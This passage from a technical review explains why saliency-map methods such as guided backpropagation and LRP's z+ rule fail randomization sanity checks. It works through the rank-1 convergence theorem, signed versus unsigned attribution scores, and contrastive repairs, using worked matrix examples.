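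After the correction, guided backpropagation still fails at the later layers, but one illustration is less convincing. Adebayo and colleagues had compared guided maps of a hand X-ray from two versions of a network that estimates a child's bone age, one trained and one with entirely random weights, and found them virtually indistinguishable. Because the untrained network's early layers were random too, the bug may have exaggerated the resemblance.

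### Signed and unsigned scores

The absolute-value maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input barely seemed to change, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The distinction came out of a dispute over an earlier version of the test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran on 200 images per dataset in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They compared only absolute values and concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, where they traced the workshop paper's result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

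One was to include black pixels, which always score 0 with a black reference and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, these zeros fill the bottom of both rankings, so the rankings agree on most of the image whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions in each is set to zero. The calibration against random noise could not reveal this effect, because noise has no zeros in common with the map.

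The other choice was to discard the signs. For an input of (4, 1, 0) and a linear function with weights (1, −2, 3), gradient times input gives (4, −2, 0). With new random weights of (−1, 1, 2), it gives (−4, 1, 0). The two maps rank the inputs in the same order by absolute value, for a rank correlation of 1, but in opposite orders when the signs are kept, for a correlation of −1. Over many random draws, the signed correlation averages zero, while the unsigned one stays positive because a large input tends to get a large score under any weights.

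Sundararajan and Taly measured both effects on 50 images of digits. When they left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave nearly the same value, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included.

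They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. As the network became random, parts of an 8 switched from positive to negative, and the scores no longer marked whole strokes. The sum of the scores also approached zero, because it equals the difference between the logits for the image and the reference. Rescaling each map to a standard brightness range hides this change.

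*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore reports comparisons of both the signed scores and their absolute values. The signed result is what one would expect from an average of true gradients, although a picture of the absolute values may mostly show the input. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the scores are trustworthy, and they agreed that visualizing attributions needed more work, since people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

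### Edges from an untrained filter

In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that a random network can produce a recognizable picture because the maps mostly reflect simple features from the early layers, which the architecture largely determines even before training. They cited earlier work in which a simple classifier recognized digits with only 2% error from the features of an untrained convolutional network.

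In the later paper, Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In an even area of the image, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so all the pixels have the same derivative, while at an edge the states differ and the derivatives therefore differ too.

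A single row of pixels shows how the gradient can mark an edge even when the filter has learned nothing. Let the pixel values be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and let the filter compute twice a pixel's value minus that of its right-hand neighbour. The filter's outputs are 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5 and 5, so only the ReLU at the edge is inactive. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is −1 and 2 at the two pixels on either side of the edge, and 1 everywhere else.

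Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but they proved it only for this one. They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most, and these methods also responded least to randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues erased everything but the edges from an image, the guided maps looked much like those of the original image. People usually expect the evidence to be along an object's outline, so a map of edges can easily seem to confirm that the network relied on the right part of the image.

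Guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues compared its maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the guided maps of a trained network left out parts of the background that the detector kept.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues also explained why the guided maps ignore the class. They began with a random network that has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Each filter $w_i$ looks at small patches $y_j$ of the image, and logit $k$ is

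$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_j V_{ij}^k \max(0,\; w_i^T y_j),$$

where $V_{ij}^k$ is the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

In the backward pass, every filter sends a copy of itself back to each patch, multiplied by its weight to the class. The copies add up to

$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij}^k)\, a_{ij}\, w_i,$$

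and the map consists of these pieces $m_j$, placed where their patches came from and added together where they overlap. For the gradient, $h(V) = V$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation keeps the same $a_{ij}$ but uses $h(V) = \max(0, V)$, which Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU. The deconvolutional network has the backward ReLU but ignores whether filters are active, so $a_{ij}$ is always 1.

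With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average of its terms. The class weights are independent of the filters, so the average splits into two factors. For guided backpropagation, the average of $\max(0, V)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive and the same for every class.

The other factor is the average of the active filters. A filter is active when it points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. Its components in other directions are as often positive as negative, so they cancel, and only the direction of the patch remains. For a patch of (1, 0), for instance, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are not. The two active ones add up to (2, 0), which has the same direction as the patch. In general, the average is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times the patch divided by its length, so

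$$m_j \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\, \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}.$$

Every patch of the map is a copy of the corresponding patch of the image. If all patches have the same length, as Nie and colleagues assume, the whole map is proportional to the image. In a real photograph the lengths differ, so the map distorts the relative brightness of different areas but preserves local shapes.

The other methods lack one of the two factors:

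| Method | Average of $h(V)$ | Average of the filters counted | Map in the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | zero | direction of the patch | noise |
| Deconvolutional network | positive | zero | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | direction of the patch | the image |

In a random network, the gradient is as likely to subtract a filter as to add it, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise that depends on the particular weights. Noise is the right result, because a random network has not learned to favor any part of the image. The backward ReLU removes the subtracted filters, so the copies no longer cancel. It also removes almost everything that distinguishes one class from another, because classes differ in which filters they add and which they subtract.

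### Small filters, pooling and depth

The averages are accurate only if there are enough filters for their size. Nie and colleagues cite a bound under which the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of values in a patch. For a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, thousands of filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

A fully connected network does not process an image in small patches. Each of its hidden neurons receives the whole image, which is about 150,000 values for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. When Nie and colleagues ran guided backpropagation on a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, the map was noise. For the same photograph, the map from a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels showed a recognizable cat. They then reduced the image to 64 × 64 pixels and gave the fully connected network 70,000 hidden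 neurons, but its map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Much of the clarity of guided maps therefore comes from the convolutional architecture.

The same theory explains why the deconvolutional network depends on pooling, which Springenberg and colleagues noticed in 2014. In the backward pass, a pooling layer returns the signal only to the neuron with the largest activation in its neighbourhood. That neuron is very likely to be active, since an inactive one has an activation of zero. Pooling therefore substitutes for the missing factor $a_{ij}$, and the deconvolutional network behaves like guided backpropagation.

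The substitution is imperfect because a neighbourhood may contain no active neuron, and pooling discards some active neurons that have a stronger neighbour. Nie and colleagues think this may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolutional maps. When they added a pooling layer to their random network, the deconvolutional map changed from noise to a recognizable cat, as the theory predicts.

For deeper random networks, they argued that the signal arriving at the first hidden layer is approximately normal with mean zero, much like the weights $V$ in the shallow network. They assumed that a single weight does not affect whether its neuron is active, which is an approximation for wide layers. A test on VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, supported the conclusion. With random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network reproduced the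 fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient gave noise.

### How far the argument reaches trained networks

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers, so Nie and colleagues offered a less formal argument for them. Trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and is left out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The map is then a partial copy of the image with much of the background missing, which would explain why guided maps seem to single out the object.

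They still had to explain why this partial copy is the same for every class. They plotted the weights leading into two neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the two histograms were nearly the same. From this they inferred that all the neurons in the layer have nearly the same guided map, and that any positive combination of them does too. The inference is weak, because weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but opposite effects, and because the gradient passes through the same weights yet differs between classes.

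Their experiments on trained networks are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and measured the distance between their attribution maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two barely changed.

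Nie and colleagues also ran their own version of cascading randomization, loading VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. As they loaded more trained convolutional layers, the guided map lost more of the background. Once the first layer of the last convolutional block had its trained weights, the map hardly changed, whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. The fully connected layers compute the logits from the convolutional features, so the guided map contains almost no information about how the network chose its class.

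When they randomized a single layer of the trained network, the effect depended on the layer's position. A random first layer made the guided map blurry, and a random layer in the third block left much of the background in place. With a random layer in the fifth block, the map was clean and without background, as in the fully trained network. This agrees with the corrected results of Adebayo and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation responds to randomizing the early layers but not the late ones.

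The explanation depends on the backward ReLU, which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use. But Sixt and colleagues found in 2020 that several forms of LRP also fail the randomization test.

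## Why later layers drop out of the explanation, 2020

Sixt and colleagues traced the failure of layer-wise relevance propagation to matrix multiplication. The product of many of the z+ rule's non-negative propagation matrices turns almost any incoming vector into the same map.

They showed the effect on a photograph by computing two z+ maps from VGG-16, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to only 0.000371. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use the z+ rule, so they have the same problem.

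### The rank-1 theorem

Let $Z_l$ be the z+ propagation matrix of layer $l$, with $Z_1$ nearest the input. The relevance of the pixels is then

$$R^{(1)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R^{(n+1)},$$

where $R^{(n+1)}$ contains the chosen logit and zeros for the other classes. Each $Z_l$ depends on the weights of its own layer and on the activations that enter from below, so a change to a later layer can reach the pixels only through the vector that the earlier matrices receive.

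The theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product converges to a rank-1 matrix:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^T.$$

A rank-1 matrix sends every vector $v$ to a multiple of the same vector $c$, because $c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$. The later layers and the choice of class therefore determine only the number $\gamma^T v$, which multiplies the whole map. Rescaling the map to a standard brightness range removes the effect of that number's size, but a negative number still reverses the map's sign. The vector $c$ varies from image to image because the early matrices contain the activations, so the maps can look specific and plausible without depending on the class.

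We can picture the proof geometrically. The columns of $A_1$ have no negative entries, so they span a cone between the positive axes. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of the columns of $A_1$ with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside that cone. Multiplying by $A_3$ gives columns inside the new, narrower cone, and so on. Sixt and colleagues show that the largest angle between any two columns never grows, and conclude that it shrinks to zero unless the limit matrix is one of the excluded cases.

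Two columns of a non-negative matrix are orthogonal if the corresponding neurons pass relevance to none of the same neurons. In the simplest example, the identity matrix, each neuron passes its relevance to a different neuron in the layer below, so two vectors that start out different remain different through any number of layers. A neuron that passes on no relevance has a column of zeros.

The theorem needs a further condition that its published statement leaves out. The proof treats all columns as having the same length at every step, but some may grow faster than others. For example, the matrix

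$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

meets the stated conditions, yet repeated multiplication leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) toward the direction (1, 1). *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) likewise allows for several limit directions, up to the number of columns. The z+ rule avoids this problem through conservation. Apart from any relevance lost to biases, its columns sum to 1, so none can outgrow the others.

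For such columns there is also a direct bound on how fast the differences disappear. Take two relevance vectors with the same total. After one layer, the sum of the absolute differences between them is at most

$$\delta(Z) = 1 - \min_{j,k} \sum_i \min(Z_{ij}, Z_{ik})$$

times what it was before. The sum in this formula is the fraction of relevance that neurons $j$ and $k$ send to the same places, and the minimum picks out the pair with the least overlap. Over several layers these factors multiply, so the bound also applies to networks of ordinary depth. *Random polymers on the complete graph* (2017) uses a similar property of matrices with positive entries, whose contraction coefficients also multiply along a product.

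### What negative entries change

The following matrices show the theorem at work and what happens outside it. In all three, the columns sum to 1, so they conserve relevance:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.4 \\ -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0.6 \\ 1.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a network uses the same matrix in five successive layers, and the signal from above is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), as if for two different classes:

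| Matrix | Result from (1, 0) | Result from (0, 1) | Cosine between the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, no negative entries | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.99999 |
| $B$, one negative entry | (4.05, −3.05) | (2.44, −1.44) | 0.994 |
| $C$, one negative entry | (−0.4, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 |

The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal vectors, so both starting pairs have a cosine of 0. With $A$, the first entries of the two vectors differ by 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two, and 0.00243 after five. The bound above gives exactly this factor of 0.3 per layer, since the columns of $A$ overlap by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Both vectors approach (4/7, 3/7) and would look the same in a saliency map.

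Some information about the starting vector remains. The signal (1, −1), whose entries sum to zero, comes out as (0.00243, −0.00243), which differs in direction from the other results but is more than two hundred times weaker. One could recover the class from such remainders in exact arithmetic, but they are invisible in a map drawn on an ordinary scale, and in a deeper network they fall below the precision of the computer's numbers.

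$B$ has a negative entry and still aligns the two vectors. Repeated multiplication by $B$ stretches the direction (1, −1) while the total relevance stays at 1, so that direction comes to dominate both results. After five layers, the angle between them is about 6 degrees, compared with about a quarter of a degree for $A$. With $C$, two layers cancel exactly because $C^2$ is the identity matrix. The signal at the top can therefore be recovered from the map at full strength at any depth.

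Outside the excluded cases, negative entries are therefore necessary to keep the later layers' influence. They are not sufficient, because alignment depends on how much more the product stretches one direction than all the others.

### Depth and width

The gradient also multiplies a long chain of matrices, and random signed matrices do align if the chain is long enough. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, studied the singular values of products of $N$ independent $n \times n$ matrices whose entries are normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/n$. A matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the factors by which it stretches the sphere along each axis of the ellipsoid. If $s_1$ is much larger than $s_2$, nearly every vector ends up close to the longest axis, pointing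 one way or the other.

Hanin and Paouris proved that, once $N$ is much larger than $n \log n$, with high probability

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} \ge e^{cN/n}$$

for some positive constant $c$. Width therefore slows the alignment, since twice as many neurons per layer require about twice as many layers. Their formulas put the average gap between the first two growth rates at about $1/n$ per layer. At that rate, a network with 512 neurons per layer would need roughly 2,400 layers for $s_1$ to reach 100 times $s_2$. Trained weights are not independent normal numbers, and a gradient also includes the ReLU masks, so this is only a guide to the scale. But it suggests why a gradient can keep its dependence on the last layer through 16 or 50 layers.

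For positive matrices, width has the opposite effect. A neuron in a wide layer receives many small shares of relevance, and their sum depends little on which neurons above sent them. If the columns sum to 1 and the entries are otherwise random and independent, each layer multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors by roughly the relative spread of the entries (their standard deviation divided by their mean) over $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in the layer. For entries that are absolute values of normal numbers, the relative spread is about 0.76, so with 512 neurons about a thirtieth of the difference remains after each layer.

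Simulations by Sixt and colleagues agree with such a fast decline. They multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, starting from the last layer and treating each convolution as if its filters covered a single position. Chains of positive matrices converged exponentially, and setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little. After seven multiplications, the columns had the same direction up to rounding error. Chains that also contained negative weights still converged if those weights were small enough. This led Sixt and colleagues to also test LRP with alpha 5 and beta 4, as well as the usual alpha 2 and beta 1.

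### Measuring the alignment in trained networks

To locate where the information disappears, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence, or CSC, which leaves the network's weights alone and changes the backward signal. They choose a layer $k$, replace its relevance with a vector of random normal numbers $v_1$, and propagate that vector downward as usual. They do the same with a second random vector $v_2$ and compare the results at each layer $l$ on the way:

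$$\mathrm{CSC}_l = \frac{a^T b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}, \qquad a = r_l(x \mid r_k = v_1), \quad b = r_l(x \mid r_k = v_2).$$

Here $r_l(x \mid r_k = v)$ is the relevance that reaches layer $l$ for image $x$ when layer $k$ starts with $v$. If the product of the matrices in between has rank 1, $a$ and $b$ are multiples of the same vector and their cosine is 1 or −1. Two random vectors with many entries are almost orthogonal, so a cosine near 1 further down must come from the propagation rule. Sixt and colleagues rejected the alternative of computing the ratio of the first two singular values of the whole product, because it would take too much computation for such large matrices.

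They ran the experiments on three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network with batch normalization, were both trained on ImageNet. They trained the third, a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths through each network.

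All the modified methods except DeepLIFT and, in part, the setting with alpha 5 and beta 4 reached a cosine of at least 0.99. LRP-0, which equals gradient times input in these networks, did not converge. The z+ rule and PatternNet, a method described below, were among the fastest to converge. Convergence did not require great depth, since the z+ rule had a median cosine above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

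With alpha 5 and beta 4, LRP converged less strongly on VGG-16 than with alpha 2 and beta 1, but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. Convergence probably weakened because the shares are larger. When a neuron has contributions of both signs, its column sums to 1 under either setting. With alpha 5 and beta 4, that 1 is what remains of positive shares totaling 5 and negative shares totaling −4, so what the columns have in common is small relative to their differences.

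A residual connection does not prevent convergence, although it adds an identity matrix, which on its own would preserve everything. If half the relevance in the earlier example passes straight down and the other half goes through $A$, the combined matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.2 \\ 0.15 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and 0.65 of the difference survives each layer instead of 0.3. The vectors still align, only more slowly.

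Sixt and colleagues also compared complete maps. For each image, they explained the logit of the correct class and that of a randomly chosen class, and measured the similarity of the two maps by SSIM. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In cascading randomization on VGG-16, the converging methods' maps stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers had been randomized, while the other methods' maps changed. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

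In these comparisons, sometimes only the sign of a map changed, for instance when a random last layer made the explained logit negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score. This is reasonable for testing the map's structure, although the sign does carry one piece of information from the last layer.

The agreement between the three measurements is the strongest evidence for the explanation. SSIM alone could have been high because both maps trace the same edges, a weakness of similarity measures that the 2018 tests had already exposed. CSC, which does not compare pictures, shows the random signals becoming more alike as they pass down through the layers.

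### What convolutions preserve

In a fully connected layer, any two neurons usually share many recipients, so their columns overlap. A convolutional filter, however, connects only nearby positions. The extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution, which processes each position of the image separately. Two neurons at different positions then have no recipient in common, so their columns are orthogonal and the theorem's exclusion applies to the layer as a whole.

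The theorem still holds within each position. After many such layers, the relevance at position $p$ is approximately $\lambda_p c_p$, where the early layers fix the pattern $c_p$ and the later layers determine only its strength $\lambda_p$. Explaining a different class could brighten the left side of the map and dim the right, but it could not bring out different details on either side.

Larger filters overlap and pass relevance between positions, which gradually removes this freedom as well. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one position in each direction, so three applied in sequence span seven positions. The last group of convolutions in ResNet-50 works on a 7 × 7 grid, and Sixt and colleagues found that its few 3 × 3 filters were enough to cause considerable convergence across the whole image. In networks with larger grids, global convergence takes longer than in fully connected layers.

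Their CSC values do not measure this global part. For convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position and reported the median, so a value near 1 means that the local patterns have converged, but the brightness of different regions may still change. On VGG-16, composite forms of LRP, which use LRP-0 in fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers, keep some class sensitivity through such changes.

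### Why DeepLIFT passes

DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative contributions, at least in its RevealCancel form, but it lets each affect the other. Sixt and colleagues considered this the reason for its success. Let $r^+$ be the signal for positive changes from the reference and $r^-$ the signal for negative ones. With $W^+$ and $W^-$ for the positive and negative weights of a layer, the signal for positive changes in the layer below is

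$$r_l^{+} = M_l^{>0} \left( (W^{+})^T r_{l+1}^{+} + (W^{-})^T r_{l+1}^{-} \right),$$

where the mask $M_l^{>0}$ selects the neurons whose activation is above its reference value. The two terms reflect the two ways in which such a neuron acts on the layer above. Through a positive weight it contributes to a rise, and through a negative weight to a fall. The rule for $r_l^-$ has the same form with the roles exchanged.

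To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange by passing $r^+$ through the positive weights only and $r^-$ through the negative weights only. The positive chain then consists of non-negative matrices, as with the z+ rule. In the negative chain, every two matrices multiply to a non-negative one, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Both chains should therefore converge, and in the experiments they were among the fastest to do so. The result is less clear on ResNet-50, where numerical instability made the measured cosine drop to 0 in the first layers.

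A single negative entry makes a large difference in matrix $C$ from the earlier example. If its −0.4 is set to zero, the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.98 after five layers and 0.9997 after ten. With the −0.4 in place, the cosine is 0.30 after five layers and 0 after ten.

The altered DeepLIFT is the closest thing in the study to a controlled experiment. It still uses a reference and differs from the original only in how the signs combine, so the reference cannot be what keeps the original sensitive to the later layers. Sixt and colleagues concluded that negative relevance is crucial and suggested that propagating it in a similar way to DeepLIFT could lead to better rules.

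### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A chain can converge even when nobody designed its matrices to be non-negative. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) proposed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which take their backward matrices partly from data. Both methods address the earlier example of a signal mixed with a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the weights (1, −1) do not show that the signal is in $x_1$ alone.

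Kindermans and colleagues call the direction in which the inputs vary with the output $y$ the pattern. For a linear neuron it is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of $y$. In the example, $d$ is unrelated to $s$, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. For a ReLU neuron, only the inputs that activate it matter, and the pattern becomes

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^T \mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^T \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]},$$

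where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over those inputs. PatternNet runs the ordinary backward pass with the patterns in place of the weights, to reconstruct the signal. PatternAttribution uses the products of weights and patterns, $w \odot a_+$, multiplied entry by entry, to obtain scores. For the example these are (1, 0), which gives all the credit to $x_1$. The denominator of $a_+$ ensures that $w^T a_+ = 1$, so the entries of $w \odot a_+$ sum to 1 and PatternAttribution conserves relevance.

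In one test on VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues estimated a neuron's signal, subtracted it from the input, and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from what remained. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was hardly better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. In another test, they divided images into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The network's confidence dropped fastest, by a large margin, when PatternAttribution scored the patches.

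Sixt and colleagues nevertheless found that both methods converge. They rewrote the pattern of neuron $i$ as

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\, w_i}{w_i^T\, \mathrm{cov}[h]\, w_i},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. Multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it toward the direction in which the data vary most, and repeating the step is a standard procedure, power iteration, for finding that direction. Every neuron's pattern has undergone one such step with much the same matrix, so the patterns point in similar directions. In VGG-16, the first singular value of almost every pattern matrix was more than six times the second.

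For instance, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 9 and 1, and two neurons have the orthogonal weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), only about 13 degrees apart. Multiplying each pattern elementwise by its neuron's weights gives (0.9, 0.1) for both. PatternAttribution therefore distributes both neurons' relevance across the inputs in the same proportions, so the relevance below this layer cannot depend on which neuron was responsible for the prediction.

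With uncorrelated inputs the products are never negative, so the rank-1 theorem applies. Correlated inputs can produce negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues had no proof for this general case, so they relied on measurements of the singular values. A chain converges if each matrix stretches one direction much more than the others, and if the direction that dominates one matrix's output is also one that the next matrix stretches strongly. Multiplying the weights by the patterns increased this difference in stretching within layers and improved the match between some layers. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than the z+ rule, but still exponentially. Sixt and colleagues noted that this analysis rests on a single set of learned patterns.

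For PatternNet, they allowed that convergence might be desirable, since the method is meant to recover a signal direction. That defence does not apply to PatternAttribution, whose scores are meant to divide up one particular output. PatternAttribution's success in the patch-removal test also shows that a method can do well on a test of faithfulness while almost ignoring the last layers. In a photograph with one main object, the regions that support the correct class may be much the same as those that activate the network in general.

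### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network or RectGrad, a related method that sets all but the largest contributions to zero. These methods apply a threshold to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a fixed product of matrices. Their random signals also aligned, but Sixt and colleagues regarded this as a different failure, better explained by the 2018 proof that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the image.

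Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proposed one explanation for both groups. In their account, guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule all discard terms that would make the backward signal less similar to the network's activations. The signal at each layer therefore resembles that layer's activations, which makes it easier for the signal at the next layer to match its own activations, until the map resembles the image. They replaced the gradient's rule in VGG-16 with one of the modified rules, layer by layer from the top. The map resembled the image more as they changed the rule in more layers, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones.

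Zheng and colleagues also argued that the rank-1 theorem is too strong. If the later layers can only rescale the map, no change to their weights should matter. To test this, they either randomized the weights in the top layers or deleted most of them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Deletion removed much of the maps' content, while randomization hardly affected them.

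This result is evidence against applying the theorem literally to VGG-16, but not against the theorem itself. Convergence in convolutional layers is partly local, so the strength of each region can still depend on the layers above. If almost all the connections at the top are missing, relevance probably reaches only a few positions, and the rest of the map goes dark. Deleting connections also produces neurons with no recipients in common, a case the theorem excludes. The experiment does show that insensitivity to random weights doesn't imply insensitivity to every change, since random weights still spread relevance widely.

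Sixt and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested every modified method or measured convergence in recurrent networks. They expected the z+ rule to fail in recurrent networks too, because unrolling such a network turns it into a deep feed-forward one. They also pointed out that the usual image collections show one class of object per picture, which hides a lack of class sensitivity. The failure may do little harm for some purposes. They argued that in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, local features are enough to predict the disease and the images contain no competing evidence, so a map of what the early layers detect could still be useful.

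## Repairs to relevance propagation and a second look at its theory, 2018 to 2022

Before Sixt and colleagues explained it in 2020, several groups had noticed that maps from the z+ rule hardly depend on the class. Some subtracted a second map that stood for the other classes, and others used a different rule in the layers nearest the output. Both changes put negative numbers back into the backward pass, but only near the output.

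### Subtracting a second map

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, described attribution as a random walk that starts at the output neuron for the chosen class and steps down one layer at a time. The chance of moving to a neuron is proportional to its activation times the connecting weight, and the walk never takes a connection with a negative weight. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. These step probabilities are the entries of the z+ rule's propagation matrices, so the method has the same weakness as that rule. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, its map for "elephant" also marked the zebra.

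Their remedy gives each output neuron an imaginary opposite, such as "non-elephant", with every incoming weight negated. Subtracting the opposite's map cancels whatever the two maps have in common. If $Z_n$ is the last layer's z+ matrix and $\bar{Z}_n$ is the z+ matrix for the negated weights, the contrastive map at layer $l$ is

$$R^{(l)} = \max\big(0,\; Z_l Z_{l+1} \cdots Z_{n-1}\, (Z_n - \bar{Z}_n)\, v_k\big).$$

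Because the propagation is linear, one can subtract at the top and run a single backward pass. Only the last factor contains negative entries.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, brought the idea to LRP. They followed the deep Taylor recipe on three pretrained classifiers and drew maps for each network's top three predictions, plus one for ten classes picked at random from its top 100. The maps for any one photograph were almost identical. Their contrastive LRP computes

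$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{dual}}),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary map for the class. The second map, $R_{\mathrm{dual}}$, starts from the same score. One version divides that score equally among all the other classes, and the other negates the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues had done.

### What the subtraction recovers

The two-neuron matrix $A$ from the previous section, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), shows why this works. Suppose two hidden neurons are active and their weights for a class are 1 and −1. The z+ rule sends all the relevance to the first neuron, giving the signal (1, 0), and the negated weights send it all to the second, giving (0, 1). After five layers of $A$, the two maps look the same. Their difference is (0.00243, −0.00243), and setting the negative entry to zero leaves (0.00243, 0). A class with the opposite weights gets (0, 0.00243).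 When the resulting maps for the two classes are rescaled to a standard brightness range, they highlight different neurons.

The subtraction therefore removes the shared pattern and magnifies the small remainder that depends on the class. Both maps must have the same total for this to work. If the second map started with only 0.9 of the relevance, the difference would be about (0.06, 0.04), which is mostly the shared pattern again. LRP's conservation keeps the totals equal, as Gu and colleagues pointed out. Zhang and colleagues broke conservation by removing the factor that makes the step probabilities sum to 1, and the share of maps whose highest point lay on the right object fell from 72.3% to 41.6% on difficult photographs.

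The remainder still has to pass through the same non-negative matrices, and it can lose information of its own. Take three neurons per layer and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

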